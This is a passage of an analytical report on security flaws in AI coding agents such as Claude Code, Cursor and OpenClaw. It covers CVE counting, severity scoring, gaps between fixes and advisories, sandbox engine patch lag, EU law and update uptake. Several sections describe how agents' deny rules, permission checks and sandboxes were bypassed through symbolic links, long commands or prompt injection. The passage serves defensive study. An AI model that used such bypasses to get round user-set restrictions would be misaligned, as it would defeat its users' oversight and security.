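The share of coding-tool flaws that get CVE IDs appears to differ widely between two research campaigns. IDEsaster, which Ari Marzouk published in December 2025, reported over 30 flaws and 24 CVE IDs. *Bad Vibes*, which Ashkenazi and Tsukerman presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, counted more than 81 reports and 18 CVE IDs, some of them reserved but not yet public.

The ratio of CVE IDs to findings is at most 80% for IDEsaster and about 22% for the Black Hat talk, but the two counted findings differently. IDEsaster counted flaws, while Ashkenazi and Tsukerman counted reports to makers. Similar flaws recurred across many products, so one weakness could add several reports to their total. A CNA may also assign a single ID to several related reports, which lowers the ratio even though each of those reports is covered. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that makers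 became less willing to assign IDs.

A researcher who reports mainly to makers with an established CVE process will collect more IDs than one who reports similar flaws to small companies. The count also depends on timing, because a maker may fix a flaw months before it assigns an ID, and a reserved ID may never become a public record. A fair comparison of two campaigns would match each report to its product, underlying flaw and current CVE status, then check both campaigns again after the same interval.

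The tallies at least show that some flaws reported to makers of coding agents had no ID when the researchers counted. This makes CVE counts a less reliable way to rank products. A maker with few IDs may have written safer code, set a higher threshold for assigning IDs, or not assigned them yet.

### What a missing ID costs

A company with thousands of computers can't read every software maker's release notes, so it relies on scanners that compare installed software with databases of affected versions. For CVE-2026-39861, for example, GitLab lists every version of Claude Code before 2.1.64 as affected and advertises its own scanner as a way to detect the flaw. If a flaw isn't in the database, the scanner won't report it, and the security team may assume the software is safe.

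The CVE ID is the identifier most widely shared among these databases, but it is not the only one. GitHub assigns its own identifiers to advisories, and GitLab uses one of these, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, to list the flaw that Anthropic fixed by rewriting its trust dialog. Scanners that use GitHub's advisories can detect such a flaw, but tools that search only for CVE IDs will miss it. Both will probably miss a flaw if the software's maker has published no advisory for it.

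Without an ID, a team also loses information that others would have added to the record. For example, GCVE's copy of the record for CVE-2026-39861 includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) of the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. On June 9, 2026, that estimate was about 0.17%. A team deciding what to patch first could weigh that low figure against the flaw's high severity score.

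A CVE ID can affect how soon US federal agencies have to repair a flaw. A directive that CISA issued on June 10, 2026 bases the urgency of a repair on how exposed the system is, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and the technical impact (summarised in *Policy Pulse*, 2026). CISA publishes data for these decisions in a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and in notes that it attaches to CVE records. An agency can still repair a flaw that has no ID, but it won't have CISA's data for deciding how soon.

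Teams can also miss a flaw when its CVE ID comes late. Google's Gemini CLI flaw, one of the most severe in any coding agent, had an advisory for weeks before it got a CVE ID. A team that searched only by CVE ID could have missed it during that time.

### Thinner records since April 2026

A CVE ID no longer guarantees a full analysis. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, previously aimed to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores and affected products. In April 2026, it announced it would do this only for CVEs that meet certain criteria. Harold Booth of NIST explained that reports keep increasing and "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

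According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, flaws still qualify for NIST's analysis if attackers are known to have exploited them, or if they are in software that the federal government uses or designates as critical. A flaw in a coding agent used mainly by private companies may meet none of these criteria. NIST also set aside most of its backlog by moving unanalysed CVEs that the NVD had published before March 1, 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", unless attackers were known to have exploited them (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

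NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. This avoids duplicate work, but it makes the maker's role as a CNA more important. If Anthropic scores a flaw in Claude Code, the NVD may repeat that score without anyone outside the company having to check it. When GitHub was the CNA, the official score at least came through another organisation, although GitHub worked from Anthropic's advisories.

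### One flaw, two scores

GitLab scores CVE-2026-39861 at 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, while GitHub scores it at 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. The gap may reflect different judgments about the flaw as well as different formulas. NVD has no CVSS 4.0 assessment of its own to compare with GitHub's.

Recalculating the score under CVSS 3.1 suggests that most of the difference between GitHub's and GitLab's scores comes from how each judged the attack. GitHub disagreed with GitLab about user involvement and how far the damage could spread, and it also recorded that the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. That fits the advisory's statement that a reliable attack needs untrusted content in the model's context.

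| Assumptions, all scored under CVSS 3.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| GitLab's assumptions | 10.0 |
| The user must also be involved | 9.6 |
| The damage also stays within the vulnerable component | 8.8 |
| The attack also depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 7.5 |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last figure is close to GitHub's 7.7, even though it comes from the older formula. The match is approximate because CVSS 4.0 treats user involvement and attack conditions in more detail.

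Assessors can reasonably disagree about whether prompt injection is something the attacker simply does or a condition that might not hold. A security team comparing scores for harness flaws should therefore read the string of abbreviations beside each number, which records these assumptions. GitLab doesn't name an assessor beside its 10.0, so a team that disagrees with that score can examine the assumptions but has no obvious person to ask about them.

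## How are flaws fixed and shipped, and do the fixes hold?

A maker can fix a harness flaw by correcting one check, replacing the method of checking, changing a default, or asking users to change their configuration. The choice affects how much of the fix the maker can complete alone and how likely the flaw is to return.

### Four kinds of repair

The quickest fix is usually to correct a single check. GitLab describes CVE-2026-24053 as an error in how Claude Code parsed one feature of the ZSH shell, so the fix probably changed only how the harness parses that feature. Anthropic could make this fix alone, because an updated copy applies the corrected check without the user having to decide anything. But the harness still relies on parsing shell commands, and shells have many other features it could parse incorrectly.

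Replacing the method can remove a whole class of errors. OpenAI did this when it stopped letting the model influence Codex's sandbox boundary, as did Amazon when it moved a Strands setting out of the model's reach. A maker can also complete this kind of repair alone, but it takes longer to build, and the new code may have errors.

A maker can ship a new default on its own, but that doesn't always complete the fix. Some changes go unnoticed. Version 2.1.90 of Claude Code began requiring approval for two Windows commands that show which internet addresses a computer has recently looked up, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Other changes disrupt people's work, as Gemini CLI's new trust model did for workflows that relied on the old one. A user who has overridden the default may also keep the risky behaviour after updating.

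The maker depends most on its users when a fix requires them to change their own configuration. Administrators use managed settings, for example, to impose rules on all of an organisation's developers. In January 2026, Anthropic told administrators to move the Windows file that holds these rules to a different folder. A later release stopped reading the file from the old folder, so an organisation that had missed the notice would have lost the rules in that file when it updated.

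Central administration makes such repairs easier. Since April 2026, companies have been able to prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched their current settings. At the end of October, Anthropic also removed the approval prompt for settings that its servers send to Team and Enterprise customers. One administrator can therefore complete a configuration repair for a whole company, but developers outside such a company still have to make the repair themselves.

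### When the notice comes after the fix

The table compares the advisory dates for five Claude Code flaws with the release dates, which come from the changelog because Anthropic's advisories omit them. It also includes two flaws in sandbox engines, which isolate untrusted code from the rest of a computer. Those two come from a comparison in *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026).

| Product and flaw | Fixed version released | Advisory published | Gap |
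|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032 | August 26, 2025 (1.0.93) | December 3, 2025 | 99 days |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | September 10, 2025 (1.0.111) | October 3, 2025 | 23 days |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59829 | September 19, 2025 (1.0.120) | October 3, 2025 | 14 days |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24053 | December 19, 2025 (2.0.74) | February 3, 2026 | 46 days |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | January 14, 2026 (2.1.7) | February 6, 2026 | 23 days |
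| gVisor, CVE-2025-2713 | March 23, 2024 | March 28, 2025 | 370 days |
| Cloud Hypervisor, CVE-2026-45782 | May 14, 2026 (51.2 and 52.0) | May 14, 2026 | None |

The Claude Code gaps may be off by a few days. The changelog gives three versions the same date, September 19, 2025, so some dates may record when Anthropic updated the notes rather than when it released the software. The five flaws are also not a random sample. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes another flaw, which had a gap of at least 49 days. It let commands write outside the project when the user had turned on automatic edit acceptance, so Anthropic does treat some failures in that mode as vulnerabilities.

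Anthropic released the fix for CVE-2025-59536 a week before GitHub reserved the CVE ID, the first visible step in the CVE process.

Publishing an advisory later clearly benefits people who update automatically. Attackers can learn from an advisory which safeguard failed and which versions to target, but this is less useful to them when fewer vulnerable copies remain. If Anthropic published on the day it released a fix, attackers would have their best chance in the hours or days before automatic updates reached everyone.

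A delay between a fix and its advisory puts people who update by hand at risk, because they may not know the update is urgent. The notes for version 1.0.93 list only a Windows keyboard shortcut and support for a network proxy setting. Anyone who decided to wait after reading them would still have had a flaw that could let an attacker run arbitrary code, and Anthropic did not publish the advisory for another 99 days. During that time, a capable attacker could have compared the new version with the previous one to look for the change.

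Anthropic sometimes announces a security fix without describing the flaw in detail. Its notes for version 1.0.124, for example, mention only a fixed "security vulnerability in Bash tool permission checks". This gives people who update manually a reason to install the release promptly, and gives attackers little they couldn't learn by comparing versions. But Anthropic has not done this consistently. The notes for 1.0.120 and 2.1.7 each mention a security fix but omit the fix for the flaw in the table, and the notes for 1.0.111 mention no security fix.

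Waiting two or three weeks after a fix to publish an advisory seems easy to defend. After 99 days, automatic updates should have reached nearly everyone who receives them, so further delay mostly disadvantages people who update by hand. Anthropic may have had reasons for the longest delay, such as an unfinished fix for a related flaw, but the advisory gives none.

Other software makers also release fixes before disclosing flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify gVisor, Google's sandbox engine, as "silent-fix-first" because its four most recent flaws were fixed 165 to 458 days before disclosure. All five Claude Code flaws in the table also fit this description, with shorter gaps. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study by Heng and colleagues in which about 86% of 312 vulnerabilities in Java software were fixed before disclosure, but they caution against applying that figure to other kinds of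 software.

Cloud Hypervisor publishes its fix and advisory together, so the gap between them is zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that this reflects the publishing arrangement, not the speed of repair. A maker could work on a fix for a year and still publish both on the same day. The gaps in the table all exclude the time between the finder's report and the fix, which is often the longer part of the exposure window. The advisories do not disclose that time.

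### One promise, repaired twice

In Claude Code, a deny rule for a file is supposed to stop the agent from ever opening it. These rules failed for symbolic links, and Anthropic fixed the flaw twice.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reports that Claude Code did not account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules, so it could access a forbidden file through a link it had access to. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) lists 1.0.120 as the fixed version. Four months after that advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reported that Claude Code had "failed to strictly enforce" deny rules when it accessed files through symbolic links. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.7.

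The advisories differ slightly. The earlier one concerns any access to a forbidden file and attributes the flaw to checks that ignored links. The later one specifically concerns reading, and its use of the word "strictly" suggests that some enforcement already existed. Different researchers reported the two flaws, and the later advisory does not mention the earlier fix.

Three explanations are plausible. The original repair may have covered only some kinds of link, a later release may have broken it, or Claude Code may have had another way of reading files that the repair didn't cover. The later advisory lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those that already had the original repair. If that range is accurate, the repair never covered the later case, so a later release is less likely to have broken it. But advisories can also list such a range when the first affected version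 is unknown.

Outsiders could check whether a fix holds by comparing the code before and after it. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* describes an attempt to find the original patch, but Anthropic's public repository had no tag for version 1.0.120 or any other 1.x version, so the analysts could not identify which functions had changed. Comparison has probably become harder since April 2026, when Anthropic began shipping Claude Code as a compiled program instead of bundled JavaScript. That slows attackers, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to check a fix.

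A user who read the October 2025 advisory and updated would reasonably have relied on deny rules to cover links, but for at least one way of reading files, the rules did not cover them until January 14, 103 days later. Low severity ratings may have made this gap easier to overlook. Tenable rates the earlier flaw low, and GCVE's *GHSA-4q92-rfm6-2cqx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's record, rates the later one "LOW", although GitLab scores it 7.5 (High).

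Claude Code had other problems with links. On April 1, 2026, Anthropic changed some allow rules for reading and editing so that they check the file a link leads to as well as the requested path. CVE-2026-39861, disclosed the same month, involved links that a sandboxed command created. CVE-2026-55607, which was public by June 29 according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55607 Claude Code* (2026), involved links in the handling of Git worktrees.

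These are separate flaws, and none of them shows that an earlier fix failed. They suggest that several parts of Claude Code resolved paths independently. If every part had to use the same code to resolve a path before checking it, a single fix could protect them all, although an error in that code would also affect them all.

### The lapsed deny rule of April 2026

After Claude Code's source leaked, Adversa found that the harness stopped applying a user's deny rules to unusually long commands and asked for approval instead. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), the flaw came from a fix for a different problem. Analysing complicated commands had frozen the interface, so Anthropic limited how much of a command Claude Code would analyse. A comment in the code described asking the user as a "safe default".

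That is true when the user has no rule about the command, because a person then decides. But someone who has written a deny rule has already decided, and asking for approval instead of blocking the command weakens that decision. Claude Code also did not tell users that their rules had stopped applying, so the prompt looked like any other. Adversa reported that the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands, but deny rules are supposed to block a command even when the model would not refuse it.

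The sharper criticism was that Anthropic already had a better fix. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, summarising reporting by The Register, describes an internal fix that used a parser called tree-sitter but had not reached public builds. A parser works out the structure of a command, which is generally more reliable than matching pieces of its text. Adversa also suggested a simple code change that could have closed this gap without the new parser.

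Public builds of Claude Code were already using the tree-sitter parser for some purpose by January 9, 2026, when Anthropic fixed a memory leak that involved it. Most likely, Anthropic had not yet applied the parser to these permission checks for all users. It makes sense to introduce a new parser gradually, since an error in it could affect every command, and the memory leak shows that this one had problems. That explains a delay in replacing the method, but not why Anthropic left the deny rules ineffective for long commands in the meantime.

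Anthropic's response to the flaw is unclear. SecurityWeek quotes no reply from the company. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, released on April 1. But the entry about weakened deny rules in that version's notes concerns the PowerShell tool, which runs Windows commands, while Adversa found the flaw in the tool that runs ordinary shell commands. Anthropic may have fixed both in that release and described only one, but the entry is not enough to confirm this.

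### Replacing piecemeal fixes

When Anthropic announced its project on command approval in May 2026, it said it expected "a more holistic fix". The repeated changes in Claude Code's changelog may explain why it wanted one. Four releases between October 2025 and April 2026 changed how permission rules treat commands that set environment variables or run through another program. In January 2026, three releases within six days each fixed a security problem in how Claude Code processed or approved commands.

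One of the January flaws probably came from a new feature. On January 7, Anthropic let users put wildcards (characters that stand for any text) anywhere in a rule about shell commands. A week later, it fixed a vulnerability in which rules with wildcards could match several commands joined together. A permission system cannot be fixed once and for all, because each new feature gives the checks something else to handle. Engineers need to rerun old tests and write new ones whenever the rules become more flexible.

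Anthropic was still making similar corrections six months after the announcement. On November 6, 2026, it made Claude Code ask before running a common lookup command with certain options. Three days later, Anthropic extended the path checks for two file commands to cover calls that use the program's full path. Neither entry mentions the project. The new method may not have shipped yet, or it may have shipped and still need such corrections.

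Anthropic has also added settings that depend less on interpreting commands. One, added on October 30, makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, whatever the permission mode, but it doesn't stop shell commands from changing files there. Another, added on November 6, denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, which suits unattended work. Both rules are simple, so they should be easier to test than a long list of permitted commands, but they help only people who turn them on.

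Other changes have loosened the controls. Since November 9, tool calls made by add-ons called mods no longer produce a permission prompt, even when the user has written a rule that requires one. Deny rules and company policies still apply. The change was deliberate, but users who relied on the prompt lost a protection through an ordinary update. Users have to read the release notes as well as the advisories to know whether a safeguard still works as it did when they chose it.

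### Flaws that come from other people's code

Even if a harness maker fixes every flaw in its own checks, its product can still contain flaws in components that other people wrote. Someone else usually fixes these, but users stay exposed until the maker ships the fixed component.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured this delay for five products that run AI-written code in isolation. A coding agent may depend on such a product as its sandbox. Of the underlying engines, gVisor and runc isolate programs without a separate virtual machine, while Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun run each workload in its own small virtual machine.

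Between May 2024 and May 2026, the five engines had 11 published CVEs.

| Engine | Published CVEs | Escapes or possible escapes | Product tested | State of the engine in that product, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | daytona | Current in the default installation |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | gVisor itself | Current |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | e2b | Unchanged for 399 days when customers host it |
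| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | arrakis | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | microsandbox | Updated every one to three months |

The CVE counts are weak evidence of which engine is safest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of their ranking because nobody had published a study of its security and its developers ran no public fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to find errors. Having no CVEs may therefore mean only that few people have looked for flaws. All the engines also depend to some degree on the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 CVEs in the same period.

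The clearest finding is that fixes were released quickly but did not always reach the products that needed them as quickly. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, and gVisor's developers released theirs before disclosure. After arrakis's developers last updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025, 12 new versions came out, two of which fixed serious flaws. One of those fixes had been available for at least 90 days when the researchers checked. The default Firecracker version for customers who run e2b themselves lacked a fix released 44 days earlier. The researchers could not see which version e2b used on its own servers.

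Sandboxes with stronger isolation were not always more up to date. Programs in daytona share the host computer's kernel, the weakest isolation in the study, yet daytona's default installation had every runc fix from the period. The virtual machines in arrakis offer stronger isolation in principle but had known, unpatched flaws. A developer choosing a sandbox therefore needs to know who updates the engine and how often, as well as how it works.

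The installation method also matters, because two people running the same version of daytona could have different copies of runc, and therefore different flaws. Users who follow daytona's instructions get a newer copy supplied with Docker. Until they read those instructions, Andronchik and Lokhmakov had assumed that daytona used Ubuntu's own copy, for which Ubuntu had declined to backport three fixes because the changes were too intrusive.

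Mature engines also have recurring flaws. The three runc flaws disclosed together in November 2025 resemble others from 2019 and 2023, and one of the 2023 flaws was a regression, the return of a problem developers had already fixed. In April 2026, gVisor's developers extended an old fix for weak random numbers to five more places in the code. Claude Code's repeated flaws in handling links are therefore not unusual, and they are not evidence that agents are especially hard to fix.

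### Editors with old browser engines

Cursor and Windsurf are modified copies of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, which is built on Electron, a framework that contains the Chromium browser engine. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron and each editor's developers before it reaches users. OX Security's *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* found that both editors were six major Chromium releases behind, while Visual Studio Code was up to date.

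In a 2025 report, OX Security counted at least 94 CVEs published since the editors' last Chromium update in March of that year. Its researchers exploited one of them, CVE-2025-7656, in the latest releases of both editors, even though Chromium had already patched it. The delay therefore left both editors open to at least one working exploit. The other flaws may not all be usable, since some may affect browser features that a code editor never exposes to an attacker.

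Cursor reportedly rejected the finding as out of scope because it considered the demonstration a self-inflicted crash. This account comes from a BleepingComputer article quoted in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The researchers replied that the flaw could do more than crash the program. Cursor's answer was reasonable for a demonstration in which users could harm only their own session, but it did not address the outdated engine that made the demonstration possible.

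According to the security company KomodoSec (2025), by late October 2025 Windsurf's release notes listed a newer browser engine, while the notes for Cursor 2.0 gave no Chromium or Electron version and users' screenshots still showed older builds. Both editors may have changed in the more than a year since then. Developers can find the engine version in their editor's About window and compare it with the versions Chromium currently supports. The newest version of Cursor doesn't necessarily have a current browser engine.

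### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes some of these practices legal duties. As adopted in 2024, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Its rules on product security, updates and public notices apply from December 11, 2027, so makers can be measured against them now but are not yet bound by them.

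The Act covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. It very probably covers Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's downloadable software. It probably also covers Codex and Gemini CLI, even though their source code is public. Open-source software is exempt only when the supplier does not make money from it, and both tools support the sale of access to models. A volunteer project with no commercial activity generally falls outside the Act, and organisations that support open-source software used commercially have lighter duties.

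Where appropriate, manufacturers will have to install security updates automatically by default, let users opt out easily and tell them when updates are available. Claude Code already installs updates automatically by default. The duty to notify users matters most for people who update by hand. In several of the cases above, they could not tell from the release notes that a version fixed a security flaw.

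The Act also requires makers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Claude Code currently combines them. For example, version 2.1.7 fixed a deny rule but also changed how the harness loads MCP tools for every user, so anyone who wanted only the fix had to accept the new behaviour.

Releasing security fixes separately from new features would be hard for a product that changes this quickly. The changelog lists nine releases between April 13 and 18, 2026. Anthropic would have to maintain an older version alongside the newest one and test each fix in both. Since January 2026, it has let users choose between a "stable" and a "latest" channel. That could be a starting point, but the stable channel, though slower, still mixes fixes with features.

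Once a security update is available, the maker must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. In justified cases, it may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. A 14-day delay would probably be easy to justify on those grounds, but a 99-day delay would need a better explanation. The Act makes no exception for flaws the maker's own staff found, so OpenAI may need to publish notices for some flaws that its CVE policy leaves out. The Act does not require those notices to include a CVE ID.

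Makers must also take care when they include other people's software, and must not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, including any in that software. An editor would have difficulty meeting this standard if its browser engine contained a flaw that researchers had publicly exploited in that same editor.

The reporting duty already in force is narrower. It applies when a maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration or a Pwn2Own entry does not trigger it. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must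 also inform affected users, including those who do not update automatically.

Makers must separately report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026 came seven months before these duties began, but a similar event today could require a report if the Act covers the product. The reports are not public, so outsiders may still learn about exploitation only from makers, victims or independent researchers.

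## Do developers install the fixes?

How soon a machine gets a harness fix depends largely on how the agent was installed. No maker of the main coding agents publishes the share of its installations running each version, so outsiders cannot directly count how many copies of Claude Code, Codex or Cursor lack a given fix. However, the makers' documentation shows where updates can stall, and researchers have measured parts of the problem in containers, CI workflows, MCP servers and self-hosted agents.

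### Where automatic updates stop

Claude Code has the most detailed public update rules. According to Anthropic, a copy installed with Anthropic's own installer (a "native" installation) checks for updates at startup and periodically while it runs. It downloads new versions in the background, but they take effect only at the next start. A developer who leaves a session open for a week therefore runs the old code all that time, even if the fix has already been downloaded.

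Other installations rely more on people to update them. In the table, Homebrew, WinGet, apt, dnf and apk are package managers, which install and upgrade software on Apple, Windows and Linux computers.

| Installation | How a fix normally arrives | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, native | Automatically, at the next start | A session left open, or a setting that turns updates off |
| Claude Code, npm | Automatically | A folder that Claude Code has no permission to change |
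| Claude Code, Homebrew or WinGet | The user upgrades, or opts in to automatic upgrades | Nobody does either |
| Claude Code, apt, dnf or apk | With the computer's other upgrades | Nobody with administrator rights runs them |
| Editor extension | Automatically, in Visual Studio Code's default settings | The user or employer has turned this off |
| Managed company machine | On the company's schedule | A limit on the newest permitted version |
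| Container image | Somebody rebuilds the image | An old image stays in use |
| CI workflow | On the next run, unless the workflow names a fixed version | Nobody edits the fixed version |
| Self-hosted agent, such as OpenClaw | The operator upgrades and restarts it | The operator has moved on |

A developer can easily be wrong about which row applies. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, Claude Code updated itself for Homebrew users unless they turned automatic updates off. According to the current documentation, they have to upgrade by hand or opt in to automatic updates. The reassurance in advisories for users on "standard" automatic updates therefore no longer applies to most people who chose Homebrew.

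Homebrew's standard Claude Code package follows the stable channel, which is typically about a week behind the newest release, so even developers who upgrade daily may get a fix about a week late.

When a harness is an editor extension, the faulty code may be in the editor itself, and developers then have to update the editor too, as with the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773.

Company administrators have the strongest control. They can set a required minimum version, and Claude Code won't start if it is older than that. They can also set a maximum, but if they forget about it, every machine stays on an old version. A third setting, `minimumVersion`, sounds like the required minimum, but it only prevents updates from installing an older version and doesn't stop a copy that is already too old from starting.

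A container image is a package of software from which people start identical, disposable environments. An agent running in one of these environments may be unable to update itself, and the usual workaround is to rebuild the image. *Switch to native Claude Code installer and add update command*, a change to one programmer's container project, is an example. The project turns off Claude Code's updater because the program is in a read-only part of the image, and provides a command that rebuilds the image and deletes the existing containers.

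Anthropic has forced updates at least once, when it required everyone on Claude Code versions before 1.0.24 to upgrade. GitLab lists CVE-2025-55284, the overly broad command list, as fixed in 1.0.4, so the requirement also applied to people who already had that fix. A forced update moves even the slowest users off old versions, which an advisory cannot do. It also breaks any build that depends on an old version, and it has to be repeated, because version 1.0.24 contains several flaws that Anthropic fixed later.

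### A simple model of who stays exposed

The unpatched share of all installations is p·a + (1 − p)·m, where p is the share on automatic updates, a is the share of those not yet updated, and m is the share of the rest not yet updated.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 installations, of which 900 update automatically and 100 are updated by hand. If 2% of the automatic group and 70% of the manual group still lack a fix some weeks after its release, 18 + 70 = 88 installations are unpatched, or 8.8%. The manual group is a tenth of all installations but about four fifths of the unpatched ones.

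With these values, halving a lowers the total only to 7.9%, while halving m lowers it to 5.3%. The maker of an agent with good automatic updates therefore gains more by reaching people who don't get those updates than by delivering the updates faster.

The balance is different on the first day. If half of the automatic group and 98% of the rest have not updated (also invented values), about 55% of all installations are unpatched, and most of those are in the automatic group. This supports a short delay before the advisory.

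The formula counts every installation equally, but some are more useful to attackers than others. An unpatched CI job that reads strangers' proposals and can access passwords is a better target than a laptop where a developer opens only their own code.

### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Nobody has published p, a or m for a major coding agent. The nearest substitute is download counts. GitHub's *displays per-version download counts* (2021) announced that npm would show each version's downloads over the previous seven days. These counts don't measure how many installations are in use, because a build system can download the same version thousands of times. They also leave out the machines that matter most here, those that haven't updated recently, such as a laptop last updated in March.

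Total downloads can also mislead. Amplifying's *npm downloads* tracks weekly figures for coding agents up to October 2026 but doesn't split them by version. For one week in the spring, daily downloads of Codex rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic. Claude Code's npm downloads fell from about 13 million a week to 8 million after Anthropic began recommending other installation methods in late April. Some users may have moved to package managers that don't update Claude Code by default, which could have lowered p.

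One small source that does list versions is mise, a tool for installing and switching between versions of other programs. On June 13, 2026, when the newest Claude Code was 2.1.177, mise's *claude* listing showed 2.1.85 as the most downloaded version, with 4,562 of roughly 63,000 downloads. That version lacks the fix for the worktree flaw, CVE-2026-55607. But the counts appear to be running totals, which give older versions more time to accumulate downloads. Also, 62% of the downloads were for Linux, where automated builds are common, and people who use a version manager are more likely than most to want to stay on a particular version.

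Container images are a clearer example of new packages that contain old copies. A snapshot of ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* from about March 2026 lists three public images that include Claude Code. The default image of Gitpod, which provides online programming environments, dates from January 16, 2026 and contains version 1.0.90. Anthropic had fixed CVE-2025-66032 in version 1.0.93, which it released 143 days before the image's date. The image has more than 20 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose image, so many of its users may never have started Claude Code. Some copies may also have updated themselves once started.

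#### OpenClaw

Scans have measured OpenClaw more directly, because some operators leave its control panel open to the internet. On February 9, 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard published a scan that found 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The researchers could sort the copies by age because OpenClaw had changed its name twice in late January and its panel's icon had also changed.

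*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review that disputes several of the company's other claims, accepts this method. It reports that 39.5% of the visible copies carried the original name (Clawdbot), 38.5% carried the second name (Moltbot), and 22% carried the current one. It concludes that the 78% with older names lacked the security fixes of late January. If so, those copies were still unpatched about 11 days after version 2026.1.29 fixed three of the flaws.

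That is a high figure for m, but it was measured at an unusual time. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible copies grew from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. Many operators had therefore installed OpenClaw only days before the fix and may not have looked at it again. The icon also shows only which period a copy dates from, not its exact version, so some copies with the current name may have been out of date too.

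Censys's own count, 21,639 on January 31, cannot show how many operators updated. Censys searched for the two older names in the panel's title, so it would have missed copies that had already changed to the third name.

The scans also provide little data on personal computers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of visible copies were on cloud or hosting networks. One of the January flaws affected even copies that accepted connections only from their own computer, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Those copies needed the update just as much, but internet scans could not count them.

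SecurityScorecard rated 63% of deployments as vulnerable, while Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that an attacker could run code remotely on 12,812 of 40,214 copies, or 32%. The two percentages must be based on different definitions or samples.

Keeping up with the fixes was hard even for careful operators. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 150 advisories appeared between February 17 and 28, while the project was still merging patches for 73 earlier ones. An operator who updated in mid-February could have been behind again within days.

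#### CI workflows

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,938 public GitHub repositories with at least 300 commits and activity in the past year, whether or not they used agents. In copies made in early October 2026, it found 9,265 current workflows that declared or configured a coding agent. Many load a dedicated action, a ready-made component that runs the agent.

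Workflows that start when someone posts an issue or comment pin 24% of their dedicated actions to an exact commit. Fixes to those actions do not reach the workflow until someone edits it to name a newer commit. The workflows identify the other 76% by a label or branch, which the action's owner can point at newer code, although labels for a single release rarely move.

Neither share measures how many workflows run a vulnerable agent. Ogenrwot and colleagues did not compare versions with advisories, and an action can install different versions of the agent on different runs even when its own code stays the same. The sample also leaves out private, small and inactive repositories, and neglected pins are probably most common in inactive ones.

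A follow-up survey would have to account for projects that stop using agents. An estimated 44% of repositories remove their detected agent workflows within a year, which ends the exposure without anyone installing a fix.

#### MCP servers

Studies of MCP servers don't provide a patch delay either. Most of the 24 records in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* lack an exact publication date, so nobody can use them to calculate how long a fix took.

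In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned internet-facing servers four times in July 2026 and confirmed 640. Of the 464 servers found in the third scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, including nine with critical flaws. Padilla could not tell whether an operator had fixed a server and moved it or had shut it down. A drop in the number of vulnerable servers could therefore reflect turnover more than repair. The scans also could not detect servers that run on a developer's own computer.

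Many MCP servers may never get a fix. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. The applications that connect to servers are also hard to check. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that 85.2% list their servers in a file, but the file's name varies between applications. Package managers record which packages a program depends on, but MCP has no equivalent for servers, so a security team has no standard place to look for outdated ones.

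### Good reasons to wait

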